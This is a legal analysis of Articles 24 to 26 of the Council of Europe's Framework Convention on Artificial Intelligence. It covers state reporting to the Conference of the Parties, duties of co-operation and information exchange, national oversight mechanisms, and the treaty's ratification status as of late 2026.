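# Reporting, co-operation and oversight under the Council of Europe's AI convention (Articles 24 to 26)

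## The treaty, its status and the Conference of the Parties

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, in which every member state has a seat. Much of the organisation's work is drafting treaties that states can join. On 5 September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

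A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. The preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), refers to this "framework character" and leaves room for further instruments on specific issues. Each Party must "adopt or maintain" measures that carry out principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, and that manage the risks of AI systems. "Maintain" means that a government may rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official but non-binding guide to interpreting the Convention, says that administrative measures can be enough and that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

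The Convention leaves so much to each government that its effect depends heavily on whether anyone can find out what a government has done. Chapter VII addresses this through Articles 23 to 26. Article 23 creates the Conference of the Parties, the forum of the governments bound by the Convention. Article 24 requires those governments to report to the Conference, Article 25 requires them to co-operate with one another, and Article 26 requires them to have domestic oversight bodies.

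All these duties fall on Parties, and a signatory is not yet a Party. By signing, a state or the EU endorses the text and, under general treaty law, takes on little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose. To become bound, it must ratify by depositing a formal instrument of consent with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and the Convention must have entered into force. Article 36 uses a separate term, "contracting State", which in treaty law includes a state that has consented to be bound before the treaty takes effect. The EU has been in the equivalent position since May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the Convention's "first Party", but this is loose usage because a treaty that is not in force has no Parties.

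### What the Convention covers

Article 3, which sets the scope of the Convention, largely determines what governments must report under Article 24. Under Article 3(1)(a), the Convention applies in full to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. In the Explanatory Report, "public authority" includes public bodies at every level from supranational to municipal, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. A company that screens benefit claims under a contract with a city would therefore fall under this provision.

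Companies acting on their own account come under Article 3(1)(b), where the duty is looser. A Party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration at signature or ratification, and may amend that declaration at any time. A Party that chooses other measures must still address the risks. Under the Explanatory Report, these measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation, so a Party could try to meet the duty with guidelines and industry codes. The drafters expected these Parties to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but set no timetable.

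The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations so far. Norway commits itself to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU makes the same commitment but ties it to its AI Act and to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems within the EU. Ukraine opts for "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, have not yet made a declaration and must choose between these two approaches when they ratify.

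Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. The Convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the drafters' view, once such a system leaves the laboratory, it must in principle comply, including in its design and development.

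The hard cases are those between policing and national security. The Explanatory Report keeps ordinary law enforcement within scope so long as national security interests are not at stake, and it keeps "dual use" systems within scope for their other purposes. If a police force uses a face-recognition system to find burglars and an intelligence service uses the same system to follow suspected spies, the Convention covers the first use, and the government may leave out the second. A counter-terrorism use by the police could be covered or exempt, and since the Convention has no procedure for classifying such cases, the government concerned will be the first to decide.

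### What the Conference of the Parties can do

The Conference consists of representatives of the Parties. They are government delegates, whereas some other treaties also have a body of independent experts. Under Article 23(2) the Parties consult periodically in order to:

- help one another apply the Convention, which includes identifying problems and looking at the effects of declarations and of the one reservation the treaty allows, for federal states;
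- consider additions and amendments to the Convention;
- make specific recommendations on its interpretation and application;
- exchange information on legal, policy and technological developments;
- help Parties settle disputes amicably, where necessary;
- work with stakeholders outside government, through public hearings among other means.

This list does not include a power to rule that a Party has broken the Convention. The Council of Europe says on its main page about the treaty that the Conference will determine "the extent to which its provisions are being implemented", and that its findings will help to ensure compliance. Article 23 has no such wording. Its closest phrase is "the identification of any problems". The Parties might use that phrase as the basis for a stronger role when they write their procedures, but nothing obliges them to.

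The recommendations are not binding either. The Explanatory Report treats them as a joint opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith. This is weak enforcement, but an interpretation that all the Parties agree on would carry real weight in later arguments about what the Convention means. The Conference's role in disputes is also consultative, and both Parties concerned must consent to its involvement.

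The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure, including those on the format of state reports, within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. It adopts them by consensus, which the Explanatory Report defines as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote. One government could therefore delay or weaken the rules, and Article 23 provides no fallback if the Conference misses the deadline. The Explanatory Report also states that the rules must make the follow-up effective. The other Parties could cite this requirement in negotiations, but it gives them no way to override an objection.

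It is also unclear who can call a meeting. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if either the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties ask for it. On an ordinary reading, the Secretary General may also do so without being asked. Paragraph 131 of the Explanatory Report first says that the Secretary General convenes the Conference "as appropriate and periodically", but then contradicts this reading by stating that "it can only be convened at the request" of the majority or the Committee of Ministers. On that narrower reading, a passive majority could keep the Conference from meeting unless the Committee of Ministers requested a meeting. With the minimum of five Parties, it would take three to request one.

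The treaty text should prevail because, unlike the commentary, it is binding. Other parts of Article 23 also support it. The Parties "shall consult periodically", and they have a deadline for their rules that would be awkward to meet without a session. But neither document fixes an interval between meetings, and paragraph 131 of the commentary presents this as flexibility.

The Conference will also depend on the Council of Europe for money and staff. The Council's Secretariat assists the Conference, and the Council's ordinary budget covers member states' share of the costs. Parties that are not member states, which would include the EU, Canada or Japan, each pay a contribution agreed with the Committee of Ministers. The Conference may also propose ways of engaging outside experts to the Committee.

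The only sanction in Chapter VII is in Article 23(8), which allows the Conference of the Parties to restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for a serious violation of Article 3 of the organisation's Statute. That article commits members to human rights and the rule of law. The Conference may take similar measures against a Party that was never a member, once the Committee of Ministers has decided to end relations with it on comparable grounds. Breaking the Convention does not itself trigger the sanction.

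### Four ratifications short

Article 30(3) requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, for the Convention to enter into force. Once this condition is met, the Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. As of 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The most recent signatory was Albania, which signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe had reported no further signatures or ratifications on its news page by 24 November.

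Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău. This counts towards the five ratifications needed for entry into force, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states.

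No individual EU state has signed. Unless one does, those three will have to come from the fifteen non-EU members of the Council of Europe that have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The remaining signatories (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) could provide at most one of the four ratifications the Convention still needs.

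Switzerland has the clearest public plan for ratification. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but officials are still drafting the necessary legislation, and the consultation on it will take place in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office OFCOM. Parliament will consider the legislation after that, so Switzerland looks unlikely to ratify before 2028. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), Moldova, Canada and Israel told a committee meeting in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification. Of these, only Moldova would count towards the three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states.

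Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords in February 2026 when the United Kingdom would ratify the treaty (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026), and asked again in a June debate (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The October list still shows only signatures for the United Kingdom, Japan, Norway and Ukraine, though Norway and Ukraine have settled their private-sector declarations.

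Some web pages state that the Convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. None of the three had ratified it a year later, and France has not signed in its own right.

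### The interim custodian

The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) make the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) "custodian" of the Convention until the Conference of the Parties exists, and task it with following and promoting signatures and ratifications. The terms run from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. The Committee of Ministers decided to set up CDNET on 18 November 2025, according to a note in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the last session of the committee that had drafted the treaty. CDNET's role is political, while the Secretary General is the legal depositary, who receives ratifications and notifies other states of them.

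Unlike a Conference of the Parties, CDNET can work before the Convention is in force, and it gives a vote to all 46 member states, including those that have never signed. Its remit also covers proposals for common standards on other new technologies, and it continues the work on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. It must also examine the conventions it is responsible for at regular intervals and report to the Committee of Ministers, but only "within the limits of the available resources".

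Because membership is wide, governments that have not signed the Convention hold 31 of the committee's 46 votes. Of those votes, though, 27 belong to member states of the EU, which is the only body to have ratified the Convention. The EU itself attends without a vote. In April 2026 the committee elected a Bureau of nine, only two of whom, from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, come from signatory states.

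CDNET has none of the authority that Chapter VII gives to the Parties. It cannot require a state report, because no government owes one yet. When Moldova or Canada describes its preparations at a CDNET meeting, it does so voluntarily. CDNET also cannot write the Conference's rules of procedure or adopt recommendations under Article 23. Under Article 28, only the Parties, the Conference and the Committee of Ministers may propose amendments, so CDNET could only advise the Committee of Ministers.

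The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the committee's next plenary for 6 to 8 April 2027. The committee's mandate expires at the end of that year, and for the Convention to be in force before then, the fifth ratification would have to come by the end of August 2027. If it comes later, the Committee of Ministers will have to extend the mandate or find another body to look after the Convention. Even if it comes in time, the new Conference of the Parties could spend its first year without rules of procedure.

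## Reporting to other states and co-operating with them

The Conference of the Parties will depend largely on what governments tell it. Article 24 requires each Party to send the Conference a report within two years of becoming a Party and "periodically thereafter". The report must detail what the Party has done to carry out Article 3(1)(a), on public authorities, and Article 3(1)(b), on private actors. The Conference decides the format and process for reporting in its rules of procedure.

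### What a report has to contain

The duty to report applies to "each Party", which includes the EU but not signatories that have yet to ratify. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report strongly encourages Parties to invite signatories to share information too, so Japan or the United Kingdom could contribute before ratifying, but neither would have to. The same paragraph uses "should" for each Party's reporting, but the Convention uses "shall". The Convention prevails, so reporting is a legal duty.

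A Party reports to other governments, and Article 24 does not require it to show the report to its own parliament, its oversight mechanism or the public.

A government must report on the "activities undertaken to give effect to" the two provisions. Elsewhere in the Convention, "activities" usually means work on AI systems, from design to retirement. Here it must mean the government's own steps to implement the treaty, because a city that uses an algorithm to decide benefits is not doing so to give effect to a treaty. A government therefore has to describe its laws, guidance and administrative measures, but it does not have to list the AI systems its agencies use or show that its measures worked.

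The better view is that a Party relying on existing law must identify the laws it relies on and explain how they apply to AI. Such a Party might claim that it has "undertaken" nothing since joining and so has little to report, but under that reading the governments that had made the fewest changes would have the lightest reporting duty.

What a Party must report about private actors depends on its declaration. Norway would have to explain how it applies Chapters II to VI to companies. Ukraine would have to name, in its first report, the "other appropriate measures" that its declaration does not specify.

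This division between public and private actors was still unsettled late in the negotiations. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, after the second of three readings, had three options for the scope of the treaty, and only one of them put public and private actors in separate paragraphs of Article 3. A proposal attached to another option would have had Parties "address progressively" the risks from private entities. With the word "progressively", the other Parties could have asked a government to show progress in each new report, but the final text dropped it, so a government can describe the same voluntary code every time.

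### Whether the report must cover oversight

Article 24 does not mention Article 26, which requires each Party to have an oversight mechanism, so a government could argue that its reports need not cover that mechanism. The drafters could have asked for details of everything done to carry out "the provisions set out in this Convention", the wording of Article 1(2), but they chose a narrower reference. Article 26 also concerns a state's institutions, whereas Article 3(1)(a) concerns AI activities.

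However, Article 3(1)(a) requires a Party to "apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities, without excluding any chapter. Many of the Convention's other duties also concern institutions and procedures. Article 14, for example, requires an effective way for people to complain to the competent authorities. If nobody checks how the welfare agency or the police use AI, the government has not applied the whole Convention to them. The Explanatory Report also describes the purpose of reporting as regular updates on the implementation of the Convention, without limiting these to particular articles. A Party's report on its public authorities should therefore cover the oversight mechanism.

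The argument that a Party must report on its oversight mechanism is weaker for private actors. A Party can satisfy Article 3(1)(b) by applying Chapters II to VI to them, and Article 26 is in Chapter VII. The Party still needs a mechanism to oversee how it meets this obligation, but Article 24 does not clearly require it to report on that mechanism. The Conference could avoid the dispute by including a question on oversight in the reporting format.

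### What the rules of procedure have to settle

Article 24 sets a deadline only for the first report. Later reports are due "periodically", which could mean every two years or every ten. The article does not mention publication, reports from civil society, or any reply from the Conference, and it does not require anyone to examine what a government sends.

The word "process" in Article 24(2) is broad enough for the rules to provide for all of this. The best argument for doing so is the drafters' statement that the rules must make the follow-up effective, and follow-up can hardly be effective if nobody reads or answers the reports. But the rules need consensus, so a government that dislikes outside scrutiny can insist on a short questionnaire and no review. Any Party can publish its own report without waiting for the rules.

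Outside groups will also have less material for checking a government's account than an earlier draft might have given them. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft would have required information about efforts to identify and reduce risks to be published "where appropriate". The final Article 16 requires documentation of risks and impacts but does not mention publication. The draft also had an article on protecting whistleblowers, which is not in the final text. Both passages were in square brackets, which meant the negotiators had not agreed on them.

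### A worked timetable

Suppose the last of the five required ratifications came on 15 December 2026. This date only illustrates the arithmetic, because four governments would have to ratify almost at once to meet it.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth ratification | – | 15 December 2026 |
| End of the waiting period | Three months | 15 March 2027 |
| Entry into force | First day of the next month | 1 April 2027 |
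| Deadline for the rules of procedure | Twelve months from entry into force | 1 April 2028 |
| Deadline for the first five reports | Two years from becoming a Party | 1 April 2029 |

The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but its two-year reporting period has not begun, because Article 24 counts from "becoming a Party". Under Article 30(3), the first five to ratify all become Parties on the day the Convention enters into force. In this example, the EU would have to report by 1 April 2029, almost three years after it ratified and on the same deadline as the last of the five. If the period ran from ratification, the EU's deadline would be 15 May 2028, only six weeks after the deadline for the rules on format.

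States that ratify later will have later deadlines. A state that ratified on 10 September 2028 would become a Party on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 January 2031 to report. Unless the rules set a common cycle, the Conference will be comparing reports from different years, and AI changes considerably in two years.

### Late and incomplete reports

A Party that had sent nothing by 2 April 2029 would be in breach of Article 24. If the Conference had not yet agreed on a format, that would be a poor excuse, because the duty to report is in the article's first paragraph and does not depend on the second. The government could describe its measures in a letter.

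If a Party's first report were late, the other Parties could raise this at the Conference as a "problem" with implementation, or seek negotiations under Article 29, the clause on disputes. They could not use the Convention to fine the late Party. A late second report would be harder to identify, because it has no due date unless the rules set an interval between reports.

It is harder to tell whether an incomplete report breaches Article 24. A government might report on time about its procurement rules and its training for civil servants but not mention the police, whose ordinary work the Convention covers. If it has adopted rules on police use of AI and left them out, it has failed to give the details that Article 24 requires. If it has done nothing about police AI, it had no activities to describe, so the report is accurate and any breach lies in the failure to act. If it regards the police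 systems as a matter of national security, it could leave them out, and Article 3(2) does not require it to disclose the omission.

Other governments could not tell from the report which explanation was true. A reporting format with a specific question on policing would expose inaction if governments that had done nothing had to answer "none". It could also include a question on whether a Party had left out any police systems on national security grounds, without requiring details. A Party might refuse to answer, but the others would at least see that it had refused.

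### One report for 27 states

Under current EU policy, member states should not join the Convention individually. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the Convention on the EU's behalf and set out the view that "only the Union should become a party". The Council of the European Union, which made the decision, consists of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe.

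The reason is that the EU treaties give the Union alone the power ("exclusive competence") to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, and the Council accepted this.

As a single Party, the EU owes one report. The decision has the Commission represent the EU at the Conference and invite each member state to send one person with its delegation. It assigns no one to prepare the Article 24 report. The Commission is the obvious author, but it would need information from national governments, because they run the police forces, courts and welfare offices that Article 3(1)(a) covers. The Council of the European Union also wants to be involved in forming any EU position, "whatever its nature".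 If that includes the report, the member states would have a say in how their own conduct is described.

The decision also requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The Commission could take this as a reason to describe only EU legislation, but the other Parties would then learn little about whether a national police force follows it. The EU has chosen to be a Party without its member states, so Norway or Japan, as a Party, could put its questions only to the EU. The better reading is therefore that the EU must also account for national authorities as far as its competence reaches. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law, and the duty of sincere co-operation between them and the Union gives the Commission grounds to ask them for information.

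Article 27(2) lets EU states that are Parties apply EU rules in their relations with one another, but this must not affect the Convention's full application with other Parties. The EU therefore could not claim that its own rules replace the Convention.

National security is a clearer gap. Under the decision, the Commission must refrain from discussing AI activities related to national security at the Conference, because national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Suppose a member state had classed a counter-terrorism system as national security, and another Party asked why the EU's report omitted it. The Commission would have no mandate to discuss the system, and the member state would not be a Party, so it would owe no answer.

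The Council of the European Union will also seek 27 votes for the EU in the Conference, one for each member state. If there were five Parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. If the rules allowed majority voting, the EU could then decide how the Conference responded to the EU's own report. The other Parties can block this arrangement, because the rules must be adopted by consensus. Under the decision, the Commission would then propose that member states join alongside the EU. Each member state that joined would have to submit its own report, which would give the Conference far more national detail than the EU's preferred arrangement. These plans are in the decision's recitals (its introductory reasoning), not its operative articles, so the EU has some room to change course.

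### What Article 25 requires

Reports may be years apart, so a government that discovers a serious flaw in an AI system needs another way to tell the others. Article 25 covers this kind of contact, with duties of different strength:

- Parties "shall co-operate" in achieving the Convention's purpose.
- They "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may have significant effects, good or bad, on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
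- The article only encourages them to help non-Parties follow and join the Convention, to involve stakeholders and non-Parties in exchanges, and to work together on preventing and reducing risks.

Parties must co-operate, but the article does not require any particular act. The Explanatory Report describes the duty as one to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance", but this is stronger than anything in the article, and the report cannot add to it. A Party would probably be in breach if it boycotted every meeting and ignored every letter, but probably not if it attended and contributed little.

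The duty to exchange information is more substantial. If several countries use the same commercial system to detect benefit fraud, and a regulator in one of them finds that it wrongly flags immigrants, "as appropriate" allows that government to protect a continuing investigation or wait until the finding is solid. The phrase cannot make sharing optional, because then "shall" would have no effect. A government that stayed silent for years without a reason would be hard to defend, though the other Parties might never learn that it had anything to share.

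The convention encourages joint work to prevent harm but does not require it. This is odd, since the Explanatory Report says that co-operation should aim specifically at preventing and reducing risks if the follow-up is to be "truly effective". The drafters also noted that support for non-Parties need not be financial.

Co-operation gained some prominence during the negotiations. In the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft, Article 1(3) provided only for a follow-up mechanism, and the final version adds international co-operation. The addition helps a Party argue that Article 25 is part of how the Convention is meant to work, but it does not specify what the other Parties must do.

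### Research findings and company data

Article 3(3) excludes from the Convention most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, but "without prejudice to" Article 25(2). The duty to exchange information therefore still covers risks from research, and Article 25(2) expressly mentions "research contexts". A laboratory may discover a danger long before anyone sells the system, and other governments can use the warning to prepare. Sharing the warning does not subject the laboratory's work to the Convention's other requirements.

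None of the three options for Article 3 in the December 2023 draft contained this exception. Two of them excluded research unless it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so states might have had no duty to share findings from harmless laboratory work. Under the final text, the duty to share covers civilian research. There is no similar exception for national security or defence, so a government need not share findings from its military laboratories.

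Article 25(2) also covers risks that arise "in relation to the private sector", but no Party can use it to force a company to hand over data. The Parties exchange information "between themselves", and the article places no duty on companies. It sets no procedure for requests and no deadline for replies, and it gives no power to obtain documents. The government that holds the information judges what is relevant, useful and appropriate to share. If Canada, as a Party, wanted test results from a developer in the United Kingdom, it could ask the British government what it knew. The British government would not have to seize the results, and the article would not override British confidentiality laws.

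Article 14(2)(a) comes closest to a disclosure duty. It requires measures to ensure that information about AI systems with significant effects on human rights reaches "bodies authorised to access" it. Each Party decides which bodies those are, and the provision does not entitle foreign governments to be among them. The provision covers companies acting on their own account only where a Party has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to them.

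### Co-operation before entry into force

Article 25 is not yet binding, but governments have begun to work together through the Council of Europe. Much of this work concerns the HUDERIA risk-assessment method. A HUDERIA Academy took place in Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's report on the drafting committee's last session, in November 2025. About 90 people attended, from justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, parliaments and security services. Several delegations were new to the method.

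Ukraine has tried HUDERIA in a sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop new products with access to regulators. The programme is for AI and blockchain start-ups, and experts from ministries responsible for fields such as health and education take part. When the Italian delegation asked what public authorities gained from it, the Ukrainian delegation answered that regulators learn which problems companies face and can adjust policy. The meeting report gives no results from the pilot, so it is evidence that governments are exchanging experience but not that the method reduces harm.

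The training has since become more specialised. According to the Council of Europe's news page, 30 people attended an academy on health in Paris in September 2026, organised with the OECD. Local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended another academy in November. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a further meeting, where participants discussed an online tool and an assessment of what private companies need from the method.

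Countries outside Europe are taking part too. Under the Council of Europe's terms of reference for CDNET, the committee temporarily responsible for the treaty, states such as Australia, Cameroon, Ecuador, Ghana and Peru may attend without a vote. South Korea and Egypt presented their AI policies to the committee in April 2026 and applied for observer status. They cannot sign the Convention now because they did not help negotiate it. Once it is in force, they could be invited to join with the unanimous consent of the Parties.

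CDNET has also admitted 34 civil society organisations as observers, but a single government can hold up an application. The Council of Europe recorded that at CDNET's April meeting, Türkiye objected to an application from the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee closed the matter, reopened it the next day at the Netherlands' request, and then could not agree on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers. A Conference that required unanimity to admit observers could face the same problem.

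Co-operation so far has mostly been training and policy discussion. The reports of the November 2025 and April 2026 meetings do not record any government warning the others about a particular AI system, the kind of exchange Article 25(2) would require in a serious case. Next, CDNET must set up an online platform for sharing experience of using HUDERIA, in co-ordination with the OECD's AI Observatory, by 30 June 2027. The Council of Europe gives "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of what the platform should collect. Article 25(2) also covers negative effects, which governments will have less incentive to post.

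## Independent oversight inside each country

Governments write their own reports under Article 24 and decide what to share under Article 25. Article 26 adds a domestic check by a body with some independence from the people it examines.

### What Article 26 requires

Under Article 26, each Party must:

- establish or designate at least one "effective" mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention's obligations;
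- ensure that its mechanisms work "independently and impartially" and have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources";
- help them co-operate, "where practicable", if there are several;
- promote co-operation, again "where practicable", between them and the country's existing human rights institutions, if these are different bodies.

A Party does not have to create a new oversight body. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that governments are expected to start by reviewing their existing bodies, which they can then expand or adapt. It also says that these bodies need both human rights expertise and technical knowledge, so an office staffed only by lawyers would probably not be enough.

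Article 26 has no grace period, unlike the duty to report. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first five Parties would need their oversight mechanisms in place by that date.

The duties to promote co-operation are weaker. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer at the negotiations, complained that phrases such as "where practicable" diluted the commitments. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) agreed that such wording could make the Convention harder to enforce. Still, "practicable" refers to what is feasible, so a minister's reluctance would not excuse a failure to co-operate, though a secrecy law that stopped two regulators from sharing case files might.

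### Overseeing a government and overseeing an AI system

The Convention also uses "oversight" in Article 8, where it means oversight of AI systems. The Explanatory Report's examples include audits, certification, tools for detecting bias and supervision by regulators. The report describes Article 8 as a general principle and Article 26 as a specific obligation.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to select benefit claims for fraud investigation. A caseworker who checks each selection before the city stops a payment is overseeing the system, as Article 8 envisages. A claimant who loses her benefits can complain to a competent authority under Article 14, and if she sues, a judge will decide whether the city treated her lawfully. The Article 26 body must check whether the country is meeting its obligations to everyone in her position, for example whether cities assess the risks before using such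 systems and whether claimants receive enough information to challenge a decision.

The oversight body may find a failure that no claimant has noticed. This matters because, as the Explanatory Report acknowledges, people may not know that an AI system has affected them. Courts would therefore be a poor choice as a Party's only mechanism because, although independent, they generally wait for someone to bring a case.

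One institution can both oversee compliance and handle complaints, since the Explanatory Report says that the authorities receiving complaints "may include" the oversight mechanism. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft had bracketed wording naming the Article 26 mechanism as a place to complain, but the final Article 14 mentions only "competent authorities". A Party can therefore have an overseer that never hears directly from the people affected, though the overseer would then need another way to learn about their problems.

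### How the drafters changed the article

The article originally provided for a more clearly defined institution with a narrower task. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called for "national supervisory authorities", which would mainly check whether developers and users of AI followed the rules on risk assessment. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaced the authorities with "mechanisms" and extended their task to all the Convention's obligations. It also added the requirement that they have the necessary powers and expertise.

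| Text | Who oversees | What they oversee |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | "National supervisory authorities" | Mainly the rules on risk and impact assessment |
| July 2023 | "Effective mechanisms" | The Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties in their domestic legal system" (paragraphs 1 and 2) |
| December 2023 and final | "Effective mechanisms" | The Convention's obligations (paragraph 1); those obligations "as given effect by the Parties" (paragraph 2) |

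The July wording came from the committee's chair, and the negotiators had not yet discussed it. By December they had settled on nearly the final text, with no square brackets in the article. Public documents do not show which governments wanted the changes. Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee's secretariat told her states' negotiating positions were not publicly accessible. She notes that the published drafts can still serve as a supplementary aid to interpretation.

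### Whose standard the overseer applies

How much Article 26 achieves could depend on the words "as given effect by the Parties". Each Party chooses its own measures to carry out the Convention. If the overseer can check only whether officials follow those measures, a government with weak measures will easily pass the check.

A country might carry out Article 16, on managing risks, through guidance telling public bodies to assess an AI system before they use it. If a hospital ignores the guidance, the overseer can criticise the hospital however one reads the phrase. But if the guidance leaves out the police and no other measure covers them, an overseer confined to national measures would have no rule to apply to them, although Article 16 covers ordinary police work. Nor could it criticise the government for failing to make one.

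This restrictive interpretation has some support. The phrase is part of paragraph 2's description of the overseer's tasks. In its 2025 proposal for the EU to ratify the convention, the European Commission used the same terms to summarise the basic duty to have a mechanism. The Explanatory Report also does so in its commentary on Article 8, with the longer phrase "as given effect by the Parties in their domestic legal system".

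That last piece of evidence is weak, because the negotiators had removed "in their domestic legal system" from Article 26 by December 2023. The commentary seems to retain the wording of an older draft. Its discussion of complaints has a similar leftover, placing the oversight mechanism in "Article 25", the article's number in July 2023.

The final treaty text supports the opposite reading. Paragraph 1, which creates the duty, refers to "the obligations in this Convention" without qualification, and the negotiators had removed the qualifying phrase from it. A mechanism that had to ignore missing measures would hardly be "effective". The phrase in paragraph 2 still has a purpose if it describes the overseer's everyday work. In many countries, officials must follow a treaty only once national law has put it into effect, so an overseer will usually apply national rules. It should also be able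 to tell the government that those rules are missing or inadequate.

Even then, the overseer would have to respect the discretion the Convention gives governments. For example, Article 16 requires testing before first use "where appropriate". An overseer could object if a government had never considered testing police systems, but objecting would be harder if the government had considered it and chosen another safeguard.

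Article 26 requires oversight of how a Party addresses private-sector risks, whatever its private-sector declaration says about Chapters II to VI. Norway's overseer would check whether the country's rules for companies meet those chapters, while Ukraine's would check whether the government's "other appropriate measures" address the risks. If those measures were a voluntary code, the overseer would need to find out whether companies followed it, and might have no power to make them answer.

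### Functional independence

The Convention does not define "independently". The Explanatory Report says oversight bodies should be "functionally independent", with enough distance from the relevant parts of the executive and legislature to do their work effectively. It allows the oversight function to be "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI.

Critics can reasonably say that this makes the word meaningless. A minister may appoint the head of such an office, set its budget and decide whether its findings become public. Article 26 has no rules on appointments, dismissal or instructions from ministers. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. ENNHRI objected at the end of the negotiations that the draft lacked "sufficiently robust and independent"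 oversight, both within countries and at the Council of Europe.

Legal systems protect independence in different ways, and the negotiators came from several continents. In the United States, which has signed the Convention, many federal agencies have an inspector general, who works inside the agency but has legal protection when investigating it. Such an official may get documents more easily than an outside commission. Article 26 leaves room for this arrangement because it requires mechanisms to "exercise their duties independently" but does not require a separate institution.

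The American example also shows that these arrangements can be fragile. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. An overseer who expects to be dismissed for an unwelcome report is unlikely to be independent in practice, whatever the law says about their investigations.

The Explanatory Report is convincing on where an oversight body may be located, but less convincing on how much control a government may keep over it. If a minister can halt an inquiry or rewrite its findings, the body does not exercise its duties independently in any ordinary sense. The report is not binding and could not make such an arrangement lawful.

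### The powers that Article 26 does not list

Article 26 requires "necessary" powers without naming any. In April 2024, after the negotiators had finished but before the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee tried to fill this gap. The Assembly brings together members of national parliaments. In a draft opinion that it adopted unanimously, the committee proposed a sentence at the end of Article 26(2) giving oversight mechanisms:

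- investigative powers;
- the power to act on complaints;
- the tasks of reporting periodically, promoting the Convention, raising public awareness and being available for consultation on how the Convention is carried out.

Ævarsdóttir, the committee's rapporteur, wanted governments to draw on the bodies' reports when reporting to the Conference of the Parties, and to consult the bodies on new laws and possible bans on particular uses of AI. Where a country had several mechanisms, they could share the functions. She suggested that if the negotiators would not change the treaty, the Explanatory Report could at least give more guidance on powers.

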